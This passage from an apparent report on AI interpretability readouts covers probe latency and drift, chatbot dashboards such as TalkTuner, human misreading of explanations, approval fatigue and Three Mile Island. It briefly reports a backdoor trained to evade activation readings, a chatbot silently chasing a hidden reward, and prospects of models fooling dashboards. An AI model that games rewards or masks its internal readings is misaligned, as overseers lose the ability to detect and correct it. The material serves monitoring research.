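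A probe that keeps exceeding its time limit would delay every token, so after five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches that probe to the default mode, which has no time limit. An engineer who relies on the system to fail closed should treat this warning as urgent.

Asynchronous probes have a different problem: a slow one falls behind and its queue fills up. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed to write a token. When the system discarded activations because the queue was full, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of all activations. When the system made the model wait instead, the probe processed every activation, but the model's speed fell by 53%. A probe that misses half the activations could easily overlook a fault lasting a few tokens, so the engineer should record how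 many it misses.

On a laptop processor running the small model GPT-2, eight faster inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time the model needed. The same delay would be a larger share on the graphics processors that run large models, because each step is much shorter, but Khatri hasn't measured it there.

Services with many users process requests in batches. In vLLM, a program for running models this way, an inline probe with a time limit delays every request in the batch while it runs. The model will also usually write at least one more token after the probe triggers a stop. The bank could delay displaying the latest few tokens so that the customer never sees the end of a stopped response.

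### When to measure again

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about one in seven it ended below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Probes for personal data declined the most.

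A small drop in AUROC can still make an alarm much worse. For a probe that detected high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 across all the updates, but the median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. After any fine-tuning, the engineer needs to check the probe on known failures and record new scores on healthy cases to reset the baseline and threshold. After quantization, a quick check on a sample is probably enough.

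The probe may not need retraining. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a function that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and then ran the old probe on the converted activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. An engineer should still measure the repaired probe's false-alarm rate before relying on the old threshold.

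Changing the serving software can make a probe's scores wrong even if the model stays the same. For some models in vLLM, the obvious place to read a layer's activations gives only the output of its MLP step, not the running total of layer outputs that the probe was trained on. The probe would still produce scores, but from the wrong activations. Khatri guards against this by running the same model in two programs and checking that the recorded activations agree to within 0.1%.

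Changes in traffic also call for a new threshold, because a new loan product, another language or much longer conversations can raise the scores of healthy cases. Even if only the base rate of problems changes, the share of alarms that are real will change too, so the reviewer may want a different threshold.

Labelled examples from the service can improve the probe as well as the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 to the training data helped significantly. The bank's reviewer produces labels by judging alarms, but these cover only conversations that the probe has flagged. To find the failures the probe misses, the reviewer also has to read some conversations that raised no alarm. At one failure in 10,000 conversations, a random sample would contain hardly any failures, so it makes sense to concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold.

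## A dashboard for chatbot users

The bank's alarm goes to a reviewer, but the customer, who has to decide whether to believe a quoted interest rate, still sees only the text. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue that a chatbot needs a dashboard beside the conversation to show users its internal state in real time, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers.

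The case for a dashboard starts from the hypothesis that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with. A model here is a part of the internal state that tracks something, such as the activations that encode the position on a game board. If important parts of a network's behaviour depend on such models, displaying them should help even someone who knows nothing about the rest of the network. A Tesla already shows the lanes and vehicles its software has detected on a screen. Tesla's engineers built that model of the road on purpose, but researchers would have to find a chatbot's models among its activations.

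Viégas and Wattenberg expect two of these models to be useful in almost any chatbot. The user model is what the network represents about the person using it, such as their age or nationality. The system model is what it represents about its own behaviour, such as whether it is producing fact or fiction. They avoid the word "self-model" because it might suggest that the system is conscious.

The idea of a user model came from a conversation in Portuguese. ChatGPT used masculine forms while advising Viégas on clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, so she could see both the first assumption and the switch, which would not have been visible in English.

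Viégas and Wattenberg call their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large network. They accepted that language models might be little more than a haphazard collection of statistics. The Portuguese conversation could not settle the question, since a program that had only learned which words tend to follow "dress" would have switched too. But their proposal doesn't depend on the hypothesis holding everywhere, because even a few interpretable quantities that affect a chatbot's behaviour would be worth displaying.

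### What to display, and how

A large network may contain far more information than fits on a screen, so Viégas and Wattenberg regard choosing which quantities to display as the most important design decision. Even accurate information can be unwelcome. An estimate of a programmer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. The user's gender can matter for clothing advice, but guessing it automatically causes problems. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest borrowing an old test for whether to speak, which is whether the remark is true, necessary and kind. They expect designers to learn what works only by trying displays with people.

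A quantity that is usually unimportant may deserve attention when it changes suddenly. In the paper's mock-up, an orange highlight marks when a chatbot switches from factual information to something closer to fiction. Safety warnings should stand out the way a low-fuel light does. The paper's example is a warning that the system is judging the user negatively. It suggests this might have helped people who talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, when it called one user "wrong, confused, and rude".

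They prefer plain gauges and lights to cartoon faces, because a face implies much more than the reading supports and a dial reminds the user that the chatbot is a machine.

The display should also show when a reading is unstable. At traffic lights, the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software is fallible. A chatbot's reading of the user's age might similarly flicker between "adult" and "child", and the user could respond by stating their age. This is a reason not to smooth the readings with a moving average, as an engineer would for an alarm, because smoothing makes the display steadier but hides the instability.

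Someone trying to get harmful output could misuse a dashboard by watching the readings to learn which prompts bring the model closer to producing it. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that this may happen, but compare the display to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to find out how fast the car will go but still makes driving safer overall. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a speedometer doesn't help drivers get around a car's safety features. A provider could reduce the risk by showing detailed safety readings only to its own staff.

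A model might also learn to fool the display, or trick a user into describing what it shows. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a readout gives people information the model may not have, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot about its own emotions. Such a norm would not help if training rewarded normal-looking readings. Keenan and colleagues made a backdoor harder to detect by adding a training penalty for abnormal-looking readings. Developers who want a trustworthy dashboard therefore also have to keep its readings out of the training rewards.

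### TalkTuner

In 2024 Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues tested the user-model half of the proposal with TalkTuner, a prototype that runs on Meta's open chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. The team trained probes on simulated conversations to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard shows the estimates beside the conversation, with the system's confidence in each, and updates them as the user writes. Weaver (2025) writes in *Inside the Black Box* that the estimates change easily. "Hi, how are you?" can change the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might change it to older adult.

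Users can also change the estimates. If someone sets socioeconomic status to high, the system adds a matching direction to the activations while the chatbot writes its answer:

h′ = h + N × w

Here h is the list of activations, w is a probe's list of weights for the chosen category, and N sets the strength of the change. If h is (3, 4), w is (0.5, −0.5) and N is 4, the new activations are (5, 2), and the probe's score rises from −0.5 to 1.5. With no added constant, the sigmoid converts these scores to 38% and 82%.

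The chatbot's answers usually changed to suit the new setting, which is evidence that the chatbot uses this information. The probes that worked best for reading an attribute were not the best for changing it, so the team trained a separate set for the controls.

The controls exposed biases in the chatbot's answers. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which a student asked about travel to Hawaii. With the user's socioeconomic status set high, the chatbot offered both direct and indirect flights. With it set low, the chatbot falsely replied that there were no direct flights. In another case, a user asked for a ten-day holiday plan and then changed the status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days without saying so. A user who saw only the shorter plan or the false answer would have had no reason to suspect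 that it was based on an assumption about money.

Nineteen students tried TalkTuner. After six turns of conversation, the user model was right 78% of the time. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The size of this gap is uncertain with so few participants, but errors this frequent could easily discourage women from using the dashboard. Readings are also least reliable early in a conversation, when users are deciding whether to take the display seriously.

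The effects on trust were mixed. Seven participants said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Weaver reports that some felt validated when the readings fitted them, while others felt watched. One was uncomfortable with an AI analysing them from behind the screen. Another reasoned that if the user model was always there, it was better to be able to see and adjust it. These reactions do not measure how often such a display would help someone spot a bad answer, and other experiments show that displays can mislead people.

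### Wrong about the user, right about the chatbot

TalkTuner's most useful lesson is that a dashboard reading can be wrong about the user but still correctly show the assumption behind the chatbot's advice. The dashboard showed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. He could see from the dashboard why the suggestions didn't suit him and correct the setting.

A display can therefore be right or wrong in two different ways, as the following cases show for a user who is a man:

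| The chatbot answers as if the user were | The display shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | A woman | The display reveals the chatbot's mistake |
| A woman | A man | The display hides the chatbot's mistake |
| A man | A woman | The display is wrong and the chatbot is right |

A test that compares the display with the user's actual gender counts an error when the display correctly shows the chatbot's wrong assumption, and a success when the display shows the right gender but the chatbot has assumed the wrong one. Someone who wants to know how the chatbot is working needs the opposite scoring. The 78% from the TalkTuner study has this weakness because it measures agreement with the facts about the users. Some of the errors may have been accurate displays of the chatbot's wrong assumptions.

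In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the nonprofit research lab Transluce measured the two kinds of accuracy separately. They used a decoder that works much like an activation oracle. They inferred what the chatbot assumed about a user from how it responded to a further request. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot gives an address in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan. They call an assumption inferred this way a revealed belief.

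The researchers applied the method to real conversations between people and chatbots, using Llama 3.1 8B. At the end of each conversation they added a request for a realistic encyclopaedia entry or obituary about the user, sampled ten responses to each request, and asked another language model which gender each response implied. The decoder's reading matched the person's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot to guess. It matched the belief about gender revealed in the model's responses 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on people's actual genders did.

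The method depends on finding requests that don't themselves influence the result. When Choi and colleagues asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had contained. They found only two requests that worked well for these real conversations, both for gender and only for the smaller of their two models. The 73% agreement is therefore good evidence for one attribute in one model, and about a quarter of the readings still did not match the chatbot's behaviour.

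The researchers also checked whether changing a reading changed the chatbot's behaviour. A decoder that read one middle layer was often good enough for a display, but they could steer the chatbot reliably only when the decoder read all the layers. Designers therefore have to test each dashboard control separately, even if its reading is accurate.

The wording of the display also matters. A man who sees "Gender: female" may read it as a claim about him and conclude that the dashboard is broken. The wording "The chatbot is answering as if you were a woman" makes the purpose of the reading clear.

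### Showing the chatbot's own traits

The first studies of TalkTuner did not test the other half of the 2023 proposal, a display of the system model. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab pursued that idea with a tool for people who design their own chatbots. A designer writes a system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's character, and the tool displays the traits the prompt is likely to produce. MIT's *3 Questions* (2026) describes this as a look inside the network before the chatbot writes anything.

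In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) measured eight traits of Llama 3.2 3B, including empathy, formality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They calculated each trait's direction as the difference between the model's average activations for responses that showed the trait and for responses that showed its opposite. Heidari and colleagues' probe for test awareness also uses a difference between average activations. The display is a sunburst, a ring of wedges in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait.

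To check the readings, the researchers had a language model write system prompts that asked for each trait at five strengths. The requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for empathy, formality, toxicity and two other traits. It explained just over half for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination, the trait that would matter most to someone trying to tell whether a chatbot was inventing facts. Shorter prompts also produced more extreme readings than longer prompts with the same meaning.

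In an experiment with 80 people who each designed a chatbot for emotional support, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 trait labels the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the readings showed. Those who saw the sunburst chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. However, they revised their prompts no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

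Participants who saw the display did trust their chatbots more at the end, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for the group without it. However, the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the display may have had less effect than the final scores suggest. If it did raise trust, it did so without measurably improving people's designs, and a safety display is not meant to do that.

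The sunburst in that study described only the system prompt. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which the display followed the whole conversation. The researchers measured six traits in Llama 3.1 8B by reading its activations at the end of each user message, just before the chatbot replied. Each score is a weighted sum of these activations, divided by the squared length of the trait's direction to make traits easier to compare. The researchers then rescaled the scores using the highest and lowest values seen in simulated conversations. A reading of 30% for "sycophantic" is therefore a position on that scale, not the share of replies that will be sycophantic or the probability of sycophancy.

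A second panel plots one trait over time, and clicking a point on it takes the user back to the corresponding message. After every turn, the display also finds the trait that has changed most, names it in the chat and makes the matching parts of the screen pulse. This follows the 2023 advice about sudden changes, except that the cue can appear even when all the changes are small, because some trait always changes most. A threshold like the bank's would deal with this. The cue also compares only the latest two turns, so a slow drift towards sycophancy might never trigger it. Karny and colleagues recognise the need for cues that cover longer periods.

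The researchers recruited 246 people for two ten-minute chats. Nobody saw readings during the first chat. During the second, one group saw only definitions of the traits, another saw a sunburst based on the system prompt, and the third saw the full display, which updated as they talked. Afterwards, each person rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers measured how far these ratings differed from the average scores over the conversation.

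In the first session, without a display, people's ratings after the chat were further from the scores than their predictions beforehand. In the second session, ratings from the two groups with a display were closer to the scores than those from the group without one by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect. The live display beat the fixed one by 0.32, but its advantage was not significant when the researchers compared ratings with scores from the start or end of the conversation. People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, while those with one did not.

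One participant's conversation shows how a fixed reading can go out of date. The fixed sunburst showed very slight empathy, but the empathy score fell sharply when the participant asked about retirement savings and stayed low for the next nine turns. The participant ignored the display and noticed from the text that the chatbot had become "incredibly robotic and uncaring". A user of the live version started with a favourable opinion but lowered it in response to the empathy reading, which swung with each question.

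The main difficulty with these results is that participants were judged by how well they agreed with the same scores the display had shown them. Karny and colleagues answer that people still had to combine the readings over a whole conversation, which is more than copying a number. But even if the scores were wrong, participants who had learned from the display to agree with them would do just as well.

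Another participant saw the live display but chose to rely on the replies, which seemed "very kind and empathetic". The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counts the participant's empathy rating as a large error. But the rating may have described the replies accurately. The researchers validated the scores by comparing them with the level of each trait that a system prompt had requested, and the two agreed very closely. They did not compare the scores with people's ratings of the replies, so a score could reflect an instruction to be empathetic even if the chatbot failed to follow it.

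The scores also responded unevenly to the conversation. On average, simulated user messages designed to bring out empathy raised the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the chatbot resisted those messages or the reading did not detect its response, and the scores alone cannot show which.

Choi and colleagues' method suggests a better test. For each display, researchers could check whether people who have it predict the chatbot's next action, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, better than people who have only the text.

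### Who gets to see the readings

Researchers already have much more detailed displays. Neuronpedia, an open platform, lets them browse the features inside language models. One of its demonstrations tracks how far a chatbot moves from its usual helpful character during a conversation, measured along a direction called the "Assistant Axis". Circuit Tracer displays the connections between features, and ConceptViz lets researchers search for features, group them and change their strength. Karny and colleagues point out that such tools require expertise, and that a chatbot user can't easily tell from a single axis which trait has changed.

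Sharkey and colleagues expect interactive tools to serve engineers, auditors and ordinary users, whose needs differ. The bank's engineer might search thousands of features to find out why the chatbot invents loan terms, while a customer may need only a warning light beside a doubtful figure.

In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) return to their proposal from two years earlier and cite TalkTuner as evidence that it is feasible. They also mention displays of selected chatbot features, built by Transluce and the startup Goodfire, that show users part of the system model and let them change it. The paper puts more emphasis on control than the earlier proposal did, and compares dashboards to the altimeter and artificial horizon, which made aircraft safer and easier to fly. It suggests that adjustable dashboards might be especially useful for protecting children. Viégas and Wattenberg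 also hope that shared measurements will lead to shared limits, since speed limits are practical only because cars have speedometers.

That would require measurements that are comparable across chatbots, which the MIT scores are not yet. Each direction comes from one model's activations, and the scale depends on the simulated conversations used to set it. If a regulator set a limit of 0.5 for sycophancy, it would allow a different amount of sycophancy in each model.

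At a 2025 workshop on TalkTuner, participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes and that simple displays can obscure how a system works. They recommended using real conversations in future studies and giving users access to the traits that chatbots infer about them. Providers may be reluctant to give that access. Weaver cites an example from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, in which a car dealer's chatbot accurately estimates how much a customer is ready to spend. The customer would benefit from seeing that estimate, but the dealer has good reason to hide it. Zittrain proposes that users ask or require operators to disclose such assumptions and let people correct them.

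## How people interpret and misread the displays

An operator who can see a model's internal state still has to work out what it means. Different experiments on these displays measure whether people like the display, trust the system, can predict what it will do, or catch its mistakes. Operators mainly need to predict the system's behavior and catch its mistakes, and people can like a display and trust the system without getting better at either.

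### Early evidence from simple models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and added the results. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

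People who saw the workings of the two-property model were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-property model's predictions. Participants also priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. Those who could see the $350,000 figure had the information to explain the error, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it.

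The researchers suspected that the numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model.

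People in the first experiment also deferred to the model's prediction. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the model's inflated price made worse estimates than people who had no model, and those who could also see how the model worked made the worst estimates.

Specialists make similar mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use tools that chart how much each property contributes to a model's prediction. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had built six problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four participants noticed. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six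 problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important properties appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. One reasoned that a college education, a full-time job and a marriage all pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Once people have a plausible explanation, they may stop looking for another, as the safety driver did when he blamed a traffic cone for the car's stops. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

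### Confidence scores and highlighted words

More recent experiments use language models and displays that could appear beside a chatbot's answer. For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, half of whose answers were wrong. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

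None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without one and 62% to 65% with one. The shading raised people's agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose about as much when the model was wrong (from 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from 83% to 89%).

People who saw a score for each step checked answers less often. They opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display may let people judge an answer without outside help. Some evidence supports this: people who saw the scores searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. However, they were no more accurate than the others.

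Poor scores may be part of the problem, because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current models often produce. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) compared several scores for the quality of a model's explanations, all shown to users under the same label. Differences in calibration accounted for about 60% of the variation in the accuracy of people's decisions. This favours improving the scores before redesigning the display, although the comparison covered only a few kinds of score.

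Explaining a score may add little. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they were paying attention to it.

Controlled experiments with readings from activations are rarer. In the chatbot-design experiment by Karny and colleagues, participants who saw the display designed chatbots similar to the control group's but ended up trusting them more. They rated their wish to use the display again at 6.05 out of 7. One participant had asked for honesty, saw that the chart showed little of it, and later reported that "the bot presented false information". The chart seems to have been right in that case, but the experiment did not measure how often the display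 helped people catch such errors.

### Explanations and written reasoning

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people puzzles in which a visual pattern was missing a piece. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could change their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

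The researchers then gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. Some groups solved visual puzzles and others logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In the table, "correcting wrong advice" means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| Task and display | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
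|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The differences on the visual puzzles could be due to chance, and the two displays also used different AI systems. On the logic questions, the written explanation clearly helped, raising accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. This may be because people can check a verbal argument step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the pattern itself.

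Even the best group corrected less than half of the AI's mistakes. Deference to the AI may not fully explain this, because the questions were hard. People without any help solved only 25% of the visual puzzles, so participants who ignored the AI would often have been wrong too.

The style of an explanation can also affect how carefully people read it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable. They had planted an error in most of the pieces and asked each person whether theirs contained one.

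| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the error people overlooked most often, and also the most common error in reasoning that models wrote without tampering. This matters for dashboards because every display leaves out whatever its designers didn't choose to measure. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced by about 39% the odds that someone would report an error, although people's stated trust stayed the same.

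People who agreed with the AI's verdict also tended to trust it more and report fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. But finding an error is a good reason to reject a verdict, so the errors people noticed may also have caused their disagreement. The researchers assigned the confident wording at random, so its effect does not have this ambiguity.

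Readers can also misunderstand how a model used its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later step, and compared their choices with measurements of what happened when the text was changed. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most people agreed, the majority choice was right only 42% of the time. A reviewer may therefore understand every sentence of a chain of thought and still be wrong about which parts affected the answer.

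### Lost attention after many false alarms

Before the bank adds a second check, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in several hundred flagged conversations has little reason to read the next one closely. This loss of attention is called alarm fatigue.

Coding assistants offer a close comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

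A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The technology site Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, one would expect alarm fatigue to cause a drop of this size within a session.

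Users rejected 39% of the assistant's proposed plans but only 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. Plans may also contain more to object to, but the figures are still some reason to show reviewers a few substantial decisions rather than many small ones.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, and pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it was designed to, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

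The control room light that indicated a closed valve showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so it was meant to help with this fault. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes of the accident.

Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media mentions unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation, water collecting in the containment building and falling pressure in the cooling system. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some useful indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

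The operators also misread the water level indicator for a tank called the pressurizer. They had been trained to keep the water in it at a certain level, and when they became concerned that the system was filling up, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The level in the pressurizer did not show whether water still covered the reactor core, and for long periods much of the core was uncovered. Even with the valve stuck open, leaving the emergency cooling at full flow would have prevented the severe damage that followed. The operators stopped the leak after about two hours and 22 minutes by closing another valve.

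The light worked as its designers had built it, but the operators took a command for a position. Anyone who relies on a readout therefore has to ask which quantity it is really measuring. Several readouts for AI systems raise the same problem:

| What a person might conclude | What the reading responded to |
|---|---|
| The valve is closed | A signal telling the valve to close |
| The model is lying | The model breaking an instruction, for several deception probes |
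| The model recognises a test | The layout of benchmark questions |
| The chatbot's replies are empathetic | The chatbot's state after processing its instructions, before it has replied |

More exact labels would prevent some of these mistakes. "Close signal sent" would have been harder to misread than a light that seemed to show the valve's position, and "resembles a benchmark question" is more accurate than "knows it is being tested". To write an exact label, designers must find out what the reading responds to, which they can do only by testing it on cases where the quantity they want to show differs from the one the reading may be tracking instead.

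### What helps people use a reading

Feedback has the best experimental support as a way to help people interpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it had correctly identified the most common colour in an animation of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether their judgment was right.

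With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%. People can therefore learn to correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low. The researchers described this learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The number b measures the person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so a typical person would treat a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as 89%.

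After each trial, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for b and w and for right and wrong answers. If every rate were 0.2, an invented value, a single mistake at 90% confidence would reduce b to 0.42 and w to 0.30, and the person would treat the next 90% as about 75%.

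Learning was much harder when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Average accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people who saw this reversed confidence failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Some probes have this fault. For example, the standard deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B gave reversed readings on lies about hazardous knowledge. Engineers should look for reversed readings before release, because many operators might never notice them.

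Feedback also helps more slowly when failures are rare. At the bank's original precision of 0.9%, a run of 50 alarms has about a 64% chance of containing no real failure, in which case the reviewer would learn only that alarms are usually false. Adding some known failures to the queue would show the reviewer both real failures and false alarms, and let the bank measure how many of the known failures the reviewer catches.

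Practice with known faults could serve the same purpose before an operator starts work. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident, and their training did not cover two independent failures at once. In 1977, operators at another plant had also cut back the emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. AI operators could practise on the models in which researchers have already planted faults. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants practised on an example model before spending 30 minutes looking for features linked to another model's errors. All the participants practised, so the study doesn't show whether practice helped.

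The experiments on uncertainty had mixed results, and most of them displayed how uncertain the AI was about its answer. An operator also needs to know how often the readout itself is wrong. When the self-driving car's display lit up a concept, it was correct only 23% of the time in the researchers' evaluation. The scores in *Believing without Seeing* come closest to showing this, because they rate the explanation instead of the answer. None of these experiments tested whether showing a probe's false-alarm rate helps people judge its alarms.

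These AI experiments also did not test a defined action for each alarm, but Three Mile Island shows why defining one matters. The emergency procedure there for a stuck relief valve did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the second valve. The bank could require its reviewer to hold each flagged answer, look up the interest rate in the official price list, then release or correct the answer. The reviewer would have to check the rate whatever the display suggested, and would learn each time whether the alarm was right.

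## Which failures the readings miss

Even a reviewer who handles every alarm correctly will miss failures that leave the readings normal. This can happen because nobody built a readout for the problem, because the activations contain no sign that anything is wrong, or because the fault is outside the model.

### What a failure leaves in the activations

Readings are most useful when the model represents a problem and a readout can show it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. An autoencoder that described the model's activations in words produced descriptions mentioning that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty"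 in a description and used the edited description to alter the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that affected the choice.

A model can also represent a problem that nobody has built a readout for, as when Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which it switched to a different language each time. In each, the descriptions of its internal state mentioned that language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. But an operator with probes only for deception and invented facts would probably have seen nothing unusual.

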